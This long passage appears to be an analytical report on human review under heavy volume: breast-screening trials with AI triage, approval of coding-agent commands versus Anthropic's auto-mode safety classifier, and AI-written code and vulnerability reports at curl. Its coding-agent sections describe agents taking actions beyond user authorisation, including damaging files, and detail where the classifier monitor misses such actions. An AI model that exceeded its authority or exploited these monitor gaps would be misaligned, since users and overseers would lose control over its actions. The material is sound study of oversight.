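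It is much less clear whether planted items also make reviewers better at finding real threats. In theory, they should counter the low-prevalence effect by making targets seem more common. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested planted items against double screening in a simulated screening task. In its second experiment, participants found more targets when the stream contained planted ones, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. Participants did not get better at telling images with targets from those without. English screening recalls about 4% of women, so a programme with 20% false alarms would need several times as many follow-up appointments.

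An organisation that plants enough items to change how reviewers behave may therefore get mostly extra false alarms. If it plants only a few, it will be slow to learn how often reviewers miss things. In the hospital study, 15 misses out of 50 imply a true miss rate between about 19% and 44% for the whole group of radiologists. Each radiologist saw about eight planted cases on average, too few to judge anyone individually. English readers also take an annual test set, but they know it is a test, and performance in research settings often differs from performance in the clinic.

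### Reading in the opposite order

The English trial tested a remedy for the vigilance decrement. Both readers normally take the images in the same order, so if their attention fades, it fades while they are reading the same women's images. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had one reader start from the end, so that the two would be most alert for different women.

The trial ran for a year at each of 46 centres and included 1,194,147 women and 360 readers. Software randomly assigned each of 37,688 batches to be read by both readers in the same order or in opposite orders. In some of the same-order batches both readers worked backwards, so a reader who noticed the reversal could not tell which group the batch belonged to.

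Changing the order made almost no difference. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, and the programme recalled 4.14% and 4.17% respectively. The researchers had hoped to detect one more cancer per 2,000 women, or 0.05 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in detection was −0.02 to 0.04 points, so the trial was large enough to show that a benefit of that size is unlikely. If an alert reader had been catching what a tired one missed, disagreements between readers should also have increased, but they did not.

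This does not rule out a decline in attention. The median batch had 35 women and took about 40 minutes at the readers' average speed, which may be too short to tire an expert. In 30 of the 46 centres, the second reader could also see the first reader's decision, which could have hidden some disagreements.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2024) used the time stamps from the same trial to study longer sessions, in which readers read the images of up to 200 women without a 20-minute break. The share of women recalled fell from 4.66% at the start of a session to 3.24% at the 200th woman, and average reading time fell from 74 seconds to 55. Detection showed no statistically significant change. The pattern was the same whether readers worked through the images forwards or backwards, so it was not caused by more suspicious images coming first.

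The recalls that readers stopped making were mostly of healthy women, although fewer objections and faster reading would also be expected from a reviewer who had stopped paying attention. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues attribute the change to the readers' threshold for recall. English readers begin a session by recalling women on slight evidence, so they can become somewhat stricter without missing many cancers.

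The evidence does not rule out some fall in cancer detection over a session. The study estimated that the odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five additional women (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Compounded over 100 women, that interval runs from an 11% fall in the odds to a 2% rise. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which the 2024 paper discusses as contrary evidence, found a 5% fall in detected cancers and a 19% fall in false alarms over the first 100 examinations. The 5% fall lies within the English range, so the two studies may be measuring the same small decline.

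Either way, the decline is much smaller than laboratory research on vigilance suggests. A mammogram stays on the screen until the reader is finished, whereas a radar blip disappears. Readers also choose their own pace and breaks. Pace seems to matter at airports too. In the study of screeners' breaks, detection did not decline over time when bags arrived at a low or medium rate, but it did when they arrived quickly.

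High volume and rare targets are therefore not enough to make the quality of review decline noticeably within a working session. This evidence covers only hours, however, so it cannot show what happens over years. English readers also have unusual support. They audit their own results against those of their peers, and each month their centres review cancers that screening did not find. The trial did not vary these arrangements, so it cannot show how much the readers' performance depends on them.

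### One reader or two

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether the second reading could be dropped for some examinations. This is a form of tiered review, though every examination still had at least one human reader. The trial recruited women from April 2021 to December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) analysed the results for 105,915 women in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*.

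The trial randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to reading with Transpara, a commercial AI system. Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they read the images first, then switched on marks showing where the AI had found something suspicious. They were instructed to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

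An interim analysis by Lång and colleagues gives the results at each level of risk for the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group:

| AI risk score | Examinations | Readers | AI marks available | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | No | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | Yes | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | Yes | 208 | 72.3 |

In the full trial, radiologists in the AI group made 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the standard group. They still found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0. The number of false alarms was similar, with 772 in the AI group and 765 in the standard group.

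Finding more cancers is useful only if some of them would have caused harm. The main test was therefore the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's requirement that AI-supported reading produce no more than 20% more interval cancers, but it does not establish that AI-supported reading reduced them.

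Gommers and colleagues also found a higher hit rate in the AI group, 80.5% against 73.8%. The hit rate is the share of all known cancers, screen-detected and interval, that screening found. Finding more cancers raises this rate even if some would never have caused symptoms. The rates imply 11 fewer interval cancers in the AI group than in the standard group (82 against 93), whereas screening found 76 more cancers. Many of the 76 would probably have appeared after the two-year follow-up, and some might never have. However, 53 were invasive, and the AI group had no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, which are the most likely to be harmless.

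### Why less fatigue may not explain the gain

Radiologists in the AI group had fewer images to read and found more cancers, but their group also differed from the standard group in other ways. They saw risk scores and marks, and they had instructions to recall nearly all of the women whom the AI rated most at risk. Any of these differences could have raised detection even if the radiologists were no less tired.

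The designers meant the scores to influence the readers. Lång and colleagues expected radiologists to miss fewer cancers when they knew an examination was high-risk, and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was low-risk. One in 14 examinations that scored 10 contained a detected cancer, so the low-prevalence effect should have been much weaker there. Most of the remaining work, if anything, became more monotonous. In the interim analysis, about two-thirds of all readings in the AI group were of examinations that scored 1 to 7, and radiologists read about 5,000 of these for each cancer they found.

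The same 16 radiologists also read for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read for. If a lighter workload left them fresher from week to week, that would have helped the standard group too. Only fatigue within a session could differ between the groups, and the English data suggest that such fatigue has little effect on detection. The trial did not measure fatigue.

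A Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues discuss supports the same conclusion. Two radiologists read every examination with AI support, so the AI saved no work, yet detection on mammograms rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000 women. The comparison group came from earlier years, which makes this weaker evidence than a randomised trial. In two other studies, detection was only 4% to 5% higher with AI plus a single reader than with ordinary double reading. They used different software and gave readers the AI's findings in different ways. To isolate the effect of fewer readings, a trial would need a group in which AI decided who got a second reader but the radiologists never saw its scores or marks.

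Showing readers the AI's opinion risks automation bias. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews experiments in which radiologists read mammograms with AI advice that was sometimes wrong. Their accuracy fell sharply when the AI made an incorrect suggestion or missed a cancer. Sánchez treats this as a warning sign, not an established effect, because the reading studies were small and simulated. Readers in such experiments may also see wrong advice much more often than they would in a clinic.

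In MASAI, radiologists recalled only 38.9% of the women the AI placed at the highest risk, despite the instruction to recall nearly all of them. This shows that they could reject a false alarm. Recognizing a falsely low score is harder, because it gives the reader no particular spot to check. Earlier studies with the same version of Transpara found that only about 45% of interval cancers had scored 10. Under the MASAI rules, the rest would have gone to a single radiologist who had already seen the lower score.

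The interval cancer results put an upper limit on the harm this could have done overall, but they come from readers who were new to the system. Hernström and colleagues suggest that detection improved during the trial partly because radiologists came to trust the AI more as follow-up tests confirmed its findings. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could also eventually lead to over-reliance. The trial was too short to show which effect would be stronger, or whether radiologists would become less skilled at reading without AI, as may have happened to some doctors who perform colonoscopies.

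## Approving the commands of a coding agent

In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. The AI company Anthropic has gone further with its coding agent, Claude Code, by replacing most human approvals with an automated check.

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act on a computer. A programmer describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads files, edits them, runs tests and tries again until it finishes or needs help. Many of its actions are shell commands, which are typed instructions that control a computer. A wrong command can delete files or alter a live database.

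In Manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, as Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains. It shows the proposed action in a permission prompt and waits for the programmer to allow or refuse it. One bug fix can involve dozens of edits and commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of agents that damaged people's files, puts the number at hundreds in a single session.

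Most prompts show only the command, on one line, and the programmer has to work out what it would do. That can be hard even if the command is short. A command to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. The programmer has what Sterz and colleagues call the causal power to stop the command, but may lack the epistemic access to know when to stop it.

### Commands and plans

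Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by early April 2026, reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%, but it did not explain in either post how it counted refusals. Newer models may also have proposed fewer bad commands, which would raise the approval rate even if people read just as carefully.

As with overrides of drug alerts, many of the approvals may be correct, because serious damage seems to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that other developers had built on the company's models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Some of these, such as emailing a customer, may have been what the user wanted.

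Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe commands, but argues that such a high approval rate suggests many users click by reflex. Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) partly support this. Software practitioners described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

Users reject plans far more often than commands. In plan mode, the agent explores the code and proposes changes before making any, and the user approves the plan or says what should be different. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of plans.

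A plan gives the user more to judge than a single command does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) counts plans and previews of file edits among the most informative things an agent can show for approval, and single-line commands among the least. Users can usually tell whether a plan is what they wanted, but judging a command takes technical knowledge of its effects. A plan also comes before the work starts, so rejecting it wastes little effort.

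The gap probably exaggerates how much more carefully people read plans. A user may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, and first drafts often need changes, so unsatisfactory plans must be much more common than dangerous commands. People who turn on plan mode have also chosen to review something. The 39% shows that users of the same product often object when they have a real choice, but it doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step within a plan.

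### Ways around the prompts

Many users avoid the prompts, for example by writing allow-rules, which approve a type of command in advance. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one such rule for shell commands as of June 2026. Five per cent allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as one approving anything run with Python. The share of users with allow-rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

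Users can also turn off nearly all checks with bypass mode, which Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* recommends only for isolated containers and virtual machines, where damage cannot spread. A quarter of interactive sessions started in this mode, and 62% of users had either used it or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Anthropic does not report how many of the bypass-mode sessions ran in isolation.

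People are more likely to skip approval as they gain experience. In the February study, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. However, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often."

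An interruption is also weak evidence that the user was checking for safety. Anthropic found that users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or to stop an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was specifically to prevent harm.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 reports of damage. Of these, 80 involved actions that users had set the agent to approve automatically, and 31 involved uninformative prompts. People report accidents and not the sessions that went well, so these counts do not measure how risky it is to skip review in a given session. They do show that a review control can fail even when nobody misreads a prompt, because users who find it annoying turn it off.

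A sandbox confines a coding agent's commands to a restricted part of the computer, so the agent can run them without asking for approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* cites Anthropic's finding that this cut prompts by 84%. Like a maximum dose limit in prescribing software, a sandbox does not rely on anyone's attention. However, it works only if someone has configured it correctly, and it interferes with tasks that need the network or other parts of the machine.

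### One dangerous command

To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked with the agent in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

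This was a planted test item, as in the studies of radiologists and airport screeners, with one item per person. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, stopped the command. Anthropic then compared their decisions with those of auto mode, in which a second AI model, called the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. It blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The figures that Anthropic gives are enough to reconstruct the full comparison:

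| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped the command | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a human and the classifier had both reviewed every command and either could stop it, they would have caught 943 of the dangerous commands, or 89.6%. The human would have raised the classifier's hit rate by about half a percentage point. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. They would have caught about 16 if they had been as likely to notice those as any others. The testers and the classifier therefore tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because the danger in those was less obvious.

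### How much of the failure was fatigue

Testers caught the dangerous command about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. The testers' fall of more than two-thirds looks like alert fatigue, but most of them approved the dangerous command even early in a session.

If the whole group had performed at the early rate, it would have stopped about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143, and the other 874 would still have gone through. A rest break that fully restored people's early performance would therefore have prevented only about one miss in 25.

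Even the decline may not be entirely due to fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the study compared testers who saw it early in their sessions with others who saw it late. Testers who read every prompt carefully would get through fewer in the same time, so those who reached 50 prompts may have included a larger share of people who clicked quickly from the start. Anthropic does not report how many testers reached that point or whether it adjusted for such differences.

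Fatigue could also have begun before the study, because testers who used coding agents at work may already have spent months clicking "approve". A fresh session would not undo that habit. The low-prevalence effect is another possible cause, since the study planted only one dangerous command among what may have been dozens of harmless requests. Some testers may also have read the command without recognising the danger.

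The testers also had less reason to care than ordinary users, because they were not working on their own code or on real projects and would have lost nothing from a destructive command. Knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful, or encouraged them to finish quickly if they thought speed was being tested. The 13.6% may therefore underestimate how well programmers protect their own work.

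People can do much better under different conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated AI assistant through a day's errands. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who reviewed each action separately blocked 59.6% of the overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

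These participants saw plain-language descriptions instead of commands, answered only 18 prompts and met an unwanted action more than a third of the time. Buying an unrequested lounge pass is also less serious than running a destructive command. Any of these differences could explain the gap between the studies. Measuring the effect of rarity would require an experiment that varies only the share of dangerous commands.

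### The classifier's own errors

A comparison of hit rates is incomplete without false-alarm rates, because a classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or the classifier stopped harmless commands in the study. If the testers refused 3% of ordinary requests, as users of Claude Code do, about 32 of them would have refused the dangerous command even if they could not tell it from a harmless one. Recognition of the danger would then explain only about 110 of the 143 stops.

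The earlier engineering post does give false-alarm rates for the classifier. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without the classifier's approval. For most other actions, the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something harmful. A fast first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flags. In tests on 10,000 actions by Anthropic employees' agents, the second stage reduced the false-alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%.

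The second stage also let more dangerous actions through. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the full system missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the first stage alone. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. Still, these error rates are good for a reviewer who must handle many harmless requests. Of the 400 requests a day considered earlier, 2 of which are harmful, the full system would stop about 1.7 harmful requests and 1.6 harmless ones. The hypothetical human reviewer stopped 1.8 harmful requests and almost 20 harmless ones.

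The classifier did much worse in an independent test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code tasks that had a clear purpose but did not specify how much the agent was allowed to change. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation, partly because over a third of all actions were file edits inside the project, which the classifier did not check. The classifier still missed 70.3% of the unauthorised actions among the 160 it did check.

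It also blocked 31.9% of the permissible actions in that group, slightly more than the 29.7% of unauthorised actions it stopped, so it could not distinguish between the two in these cases. Ji and colleagues emphasise that they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks, so their results do not contradict the company's figures for ordinary use. They also tested an early version of the classifier. Anthropic has since strengthened it with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and its miss rate on Apollo's simulated attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were openly malicious, however, so the improvement may not extend to ambiguous instructions.

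Anthropic's analysis of the classifier's misses points to the same weakness. In most of those it examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks the agent to clean up some proposed changes, without saying that it is allowed to overwrite the project's history. The classifier has to infer what the user meant, which the user already knows, so human review could help here if the prompt makes clear what the agent is about to do. The 1,053 testers were not working on their own projects, so the study gave them little chance to use this knowledge.

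### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two kinds of review in actual use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live database.

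Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested.

These are shares of the flagged sessions, though, not of all sessions, so they could differ even if the two modes were equally safe. For example, each mode might have had 10,000 sessions, with serious harm in 10 of them. If the monitoring flagged 160 manual sessions and 400 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.5%. This could happen if the monitoring tended to flag dangerous attempts that the classifier had already blocked. Anthropic does not say how many sessions the monitoring flagged in each mode or what share of all sessions they were.

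Users also chose their own mode. Anthropic had advised people to review changes to important systems themselves, so anyone who followed that advice would have done their riskiest work under manual approval. Manual sessions may also have included users with broad allow-rules, whose commands often ran without anyone seeing them. If so, the comparison would still show how people use manual mode, but it would be weaker evidence of what happens when they read the prompts. Randomly assigning users to a mode could separate these explanations.

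### Automated review as the default

Auto mode began as a research preview for users on the Team plan, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 7 August 2026 the company announced that auto mode would become the default a week later for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise customers could still choose whether to adopt it. Anthropic's later documentation lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. One exception is that sessions start in Manual mode for organisations that use a special configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law.

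The company had commercial as well as safety reasons for the change. Agents that rarely stop can take on longer tasks, and *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions. This commercial interest is a reason to want the tester study's commands, false-alarm rates and individual results, so that others can check it, though it does not make the study wrong.

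Outside commentators mostly agreed that people are poor at approving commands one by one. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) called confirmation fatigue real and thought auto mode better than constant approvals. He noted that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent confirmation, especially of its resistance to hidden instructions in material that the agent reads. Makandra's *Auto Mode in Claude Code* argued that a classifier cannot be as safe as thoroughly inspecting every request by hand, but that people are slow at this and tend to click blindly.

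Anthropic's position is similar. It conceded in its engineering post that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. In August it still recommended a form of tiered review, in which users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

The advice assigns the most dangerous commands to human reviewers, even though they caught just 13.6% of them. This makes more sense if people read more carefully when they know an action is risky and have only a few to check. Some Anthropic customers work this way. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Gusto, a payroll and human resources company, who leaves auto mode and verifies each action by hand when he works on production systems. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same when the agent's comments will go to other teams.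 Anthropic selected these customers, and nobody has measured how many dangerous commands such reviewers catch.

In auto mode, Claude Code starts showing permission prompts again if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user sees fewer prompts overall, and a larger share of them should concern real problems, which ought to help with both overload and the low-prevalence effect.

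In one group of Yan's experiment, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no more than participants who reviewed all 18 actions. A third group wrote rules in advance for types of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. They then approved 66.8% of the actions they saw that went beyond the task, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed every action.

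Part of the third group joined after random assignment had ended, and its members saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask", so the last comparison is weaker evidence than a fully randomised one. Even so, Yan found no reliable difference in how much control the three groups felt they had. A user's sense of control is therefore a poor guide to how much an approval step protects them.

With fewer commands to approve, programmers do more of their checking after the agent has finished. At Nuro, an agent worked from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and left three sets of proposed code changes for an engineer to review in the morning.

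## Reviewing code written by AI

Programmers usually submit finished code as a pull request, a proposal to change a project's shared code. It shows every line that would be added or removed. A reviewer can approve the request, ask for changes or just comment. Many teams require approval from a person other than the author before anyone can merge a pull request into the shared code. If an AI agent wrote the code, the reviewer may be the first person to read it.

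Reviewing a pull request is more like judging one of Claude Code's plans than approving a single command, because the reviewer sees the whole change and can object to its design as well as its safety. Since reviewers have so much to decide, they should stay more attentive than they do with permission prompts, but agents can write code much faster than people can read it.

### Approval rates over time

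In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked at whether reviewers become less demanding as they see more code from agents. They used about seven months of 2025 data from public GitHub projects and selected the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. These people had written 11,429 reviews in total.

Between the earlier and later half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers (52%) became more approving and 28% became less so. The median delay between the opening of a pull request and the review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. The changes look larger when the reviews are in tenths:

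| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Yu and colleagues also report change-request rates of 11.2% and 5.6% for the two halves, but their figures for the tenths imply about 9% and 7%.

Even in the last tenth, reviewers approved less than half the time, whereas users of Claude Code approve well over 90% of commands. Most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict. A pull request can go through several reviews before someone approves it, so the low approval rate does not mean that most of the agents' work failed.

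### Trust, backlog or habituation

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. The first is justified trust, meaning that reviewers approved more code because the code had improved. The companies behind the four main agents all updated them during 2025.

Over the same months, the approval rate for human-written code fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. The rate for agents' code was 30.7% in January, but by June it was about 10 points higher than the rate for human-written code. Reviewers had therefore not become more lenient towards everyone. Agents' code could have improved, or reviewers could have grown used to agents' code in particular. Developers may also have started giving agents the easier tasks, leaving the harder ones to people.

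Yu and colleagues tried to rule out improvement by separating each reviewer's experience from the calendar date, and found that approval rose with experience. But each reviewer's experience increases as time passes, and half of the reviewers had done 17 reviews or fewer, which is very little data for separating the two effects.

The second explanation is a growing backlog. This would account for the longer delay, which includes the time a pull request spends waiting and so does not measure how long anyone spent reading. But a backlog should also have made reviewers hastier with human-written code, and they approved less of it. The reviews that took longest were also not clearly more likely to end in approval.

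Yu and colleagues favour the third explanation, habituation, mainly because reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points also wrote about half a comment less per review. Reviewers with a stable approval rate wrote about as many comments as before. The researchers argue that a reviewer whose trust was justified would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly.

Comments are a poor measure of how closely reviewers read code. People comment mostly on what they want changed, so someone who reads every line of a good pull request may have nothing to write. Better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments, and the reviewers whose approvals rose most would also be the ones whose comments fell most.

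The study did not measure code quality, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, so it cannot show whether the hit rate fell. Researchers could test this by planting known faults in the code for each person's early and late reviews, or by tracing later bugs back to the reviews where they were missed.

### When submissions double

Suppose a team receives 20 pull requests a week and has ten hours to review them, or 30 minutes each. AI tools then double the number to 40, but the team still has only ten hours for review.

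If the reviewers still spend 30 minutes on each request, they finish 20 a week and the backlog grows by 20. After ten weeks there are 200 requests in the queue, and a new one has to wait ten weeks. To stop the backlog from growing, the reviewers must cut their time to 15 minutes per request. At 20 minutes, they finish 30 a week and the backlog still grows by ten.

This would happen even if the reviewers never got tired or bored. The team can avoid it only by adding review hours, accepting fewer submissions or merging some code without human review.

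*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The company's total grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5.

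Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests, and the median request had also grown from 35 changed lines to 61. The company coped mainly by letting more code through without human review:

| Share of pull requests | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

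As a rough estimate from these shares and the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, and the number on which a reviewer wrote a comment rose by about two-thirds.

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If habituation were the main cause, reviewers should have commented on fewer pull requests. Instead, they seem to have had a fixed capacity for detailed review, which covered a shrinking share of the code. Some of the silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, but there is no way to tell which ones from the study.

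Reviewers at this company were also no more lenient with AI-written code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first review to merging. This is hard to reconcile with the habituation that Yu and colleagues suspect, but the two studies cover different settings, and a company's own engineers may know the code better than reviewers on public projects do.

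### What a flat revert rate can show

The share of pull requests that were reverts (pull requests that cancel an earlier one) fell slightly, and it did not rise for developers after they adopted AI. If reviewers had been missing more faults, the company might have had to undo more changes. The merge rate fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat.

The revert rate is good evidence against a sudden increase in changes so bad that developers soon had to withdraw them, but much weaker evidence that the code was as good as before. Developers revert only the faults they notice, and with less human review there are fewer people to notice them. A security hole can go unnoticed in working code for years, and most of the AI-written code was no more than five months old when the data ended, because the steepest rise came after November 2025.

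Developers can also repair a fault with another change instead of a revert. Bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests overall. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixed new or old faults. They found that after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. This is evidence against a surge of quick repairs, but the data did not link fixes to the code that caused the problem.

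A more favourable explanation is that human review never caught many of the faults that lead to reverts. Automated tests and AI reviewers might catch those faults just as well, in which case the company lost little by reviewing less. A flat revert rate is equally consistent with this explanation and with a growing number of hidden faults.

### The flood of reports at curl

Open-source projects have less control over their workload, because anyone can submit work to them and volunteers often do the reviewing. One of the best-documented cases is curl, a free data-transfer program with billions of installations. Its problem began with reports of security flaws, each of which someone on the project has to assess.

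From April 2019, curl paid people who found real flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the scheme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and over $100,000 in rewards. The share of reports that turned out to be vulnerabilities fell from more than 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025, as people sent in reports of flaws that AI models had invented or badly misjudged.

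Each report took three or four of the seven people on curl's security team between 30 minutes and three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. If every report took this long, the team would spend 30 to 240 hours for each real vulnerability if 5% of reports were real, compared with 10 to 80 hours if 15% were. Some members had perhaps three hours a week for curl. As Stenberg put it, "The better crap we get, the worse the problem gets." Obvious rubbish took only minutes to dismiss, so convincing but false reports took the most time.

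He first tried to discourage bad reports. LWN, a news site about open-source software, describes a form on which people had to declare whether they had used AI. The form worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting that they had used AI. People he banned could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. Curl ended the payments at the end of January 2026.

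Other maintainers had similar complaints. ITPro reported that Seth Larson, who sorts security reports for several open-source projects, had seen more reports hallucinated by AI models, and that the effort wasted on them was contributing to burnout.

Then the reports improved. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg wrote that curl had returned in March to HackerOne, the platform it used for reports, and that the worthless submissions had stopped. That spring, the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen reported in *Nödrop* that curl was receiving one report a day, up from an average of one every 50 hours in 2025. Of the new reports, 15% to 16% were vulnerabilities and another 30% were ordinary bugs. At those rates, the number of real vulnerabilities reported per week had risen about sixfold.

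Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js described much the same change, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. Stenberg attributed it mainly to better AI tools, since it also occurred in projects that did not use HackerOne.

The base rate of real flaws had recovered, which should make it easier to stay alert. But the overload got worse, because a report about a real flaw takes longer to deal with than a fake one. In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg estimated that each issue took hours to days of work. The team also couldn't simply refuse reports made with AI. In *ignore the slop* (2026), he argued that most were now accurate, and that ignoring a real vulnerability because of how somebody found it would betray curl's users.

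Later that month, curl received about ten reports a day over a weekend and the days that followed. In his weekly newsletter, *Daniel's week* (2026), Stenberg announced that curl would handle flaws of low or medium severity in public and keep only the more serious ones private. This tiered review reserves the small security team's time for the worst flaws. On 5 November, a single automated email from Anthropic's scanning service, which curl had asked to join, reported 45 vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) that the service rated 44 of them as low severity.

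None of this shows that curl's team became worse at recognising real flaws, because nobody has measured how many it wrongly dismisses. Unlike a hospital doctor dealing with drug alerts, the team could also influence the reports it received, by removing the reward and changing its rules.

Pull requests had caused curl less trouble, because about 200 automated checks must pass before anyone spends time on one. By October 2026, though, the number written with AI help was rising steeply, and curl limited each contributor to two open pull requests at a time. Stenberg suspected that some contributors did not understand the changes their agents had produced.

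### Learning to check code

A contributor who doesn't understand a change cannot check it, which leaves more for the reviewer to catch. Many of today's reviewers learned to find faults by writing code and fixing their own mistakes. The next generation of reviewers may not get that practice, as with the plant operators in Bainbridge's paper.

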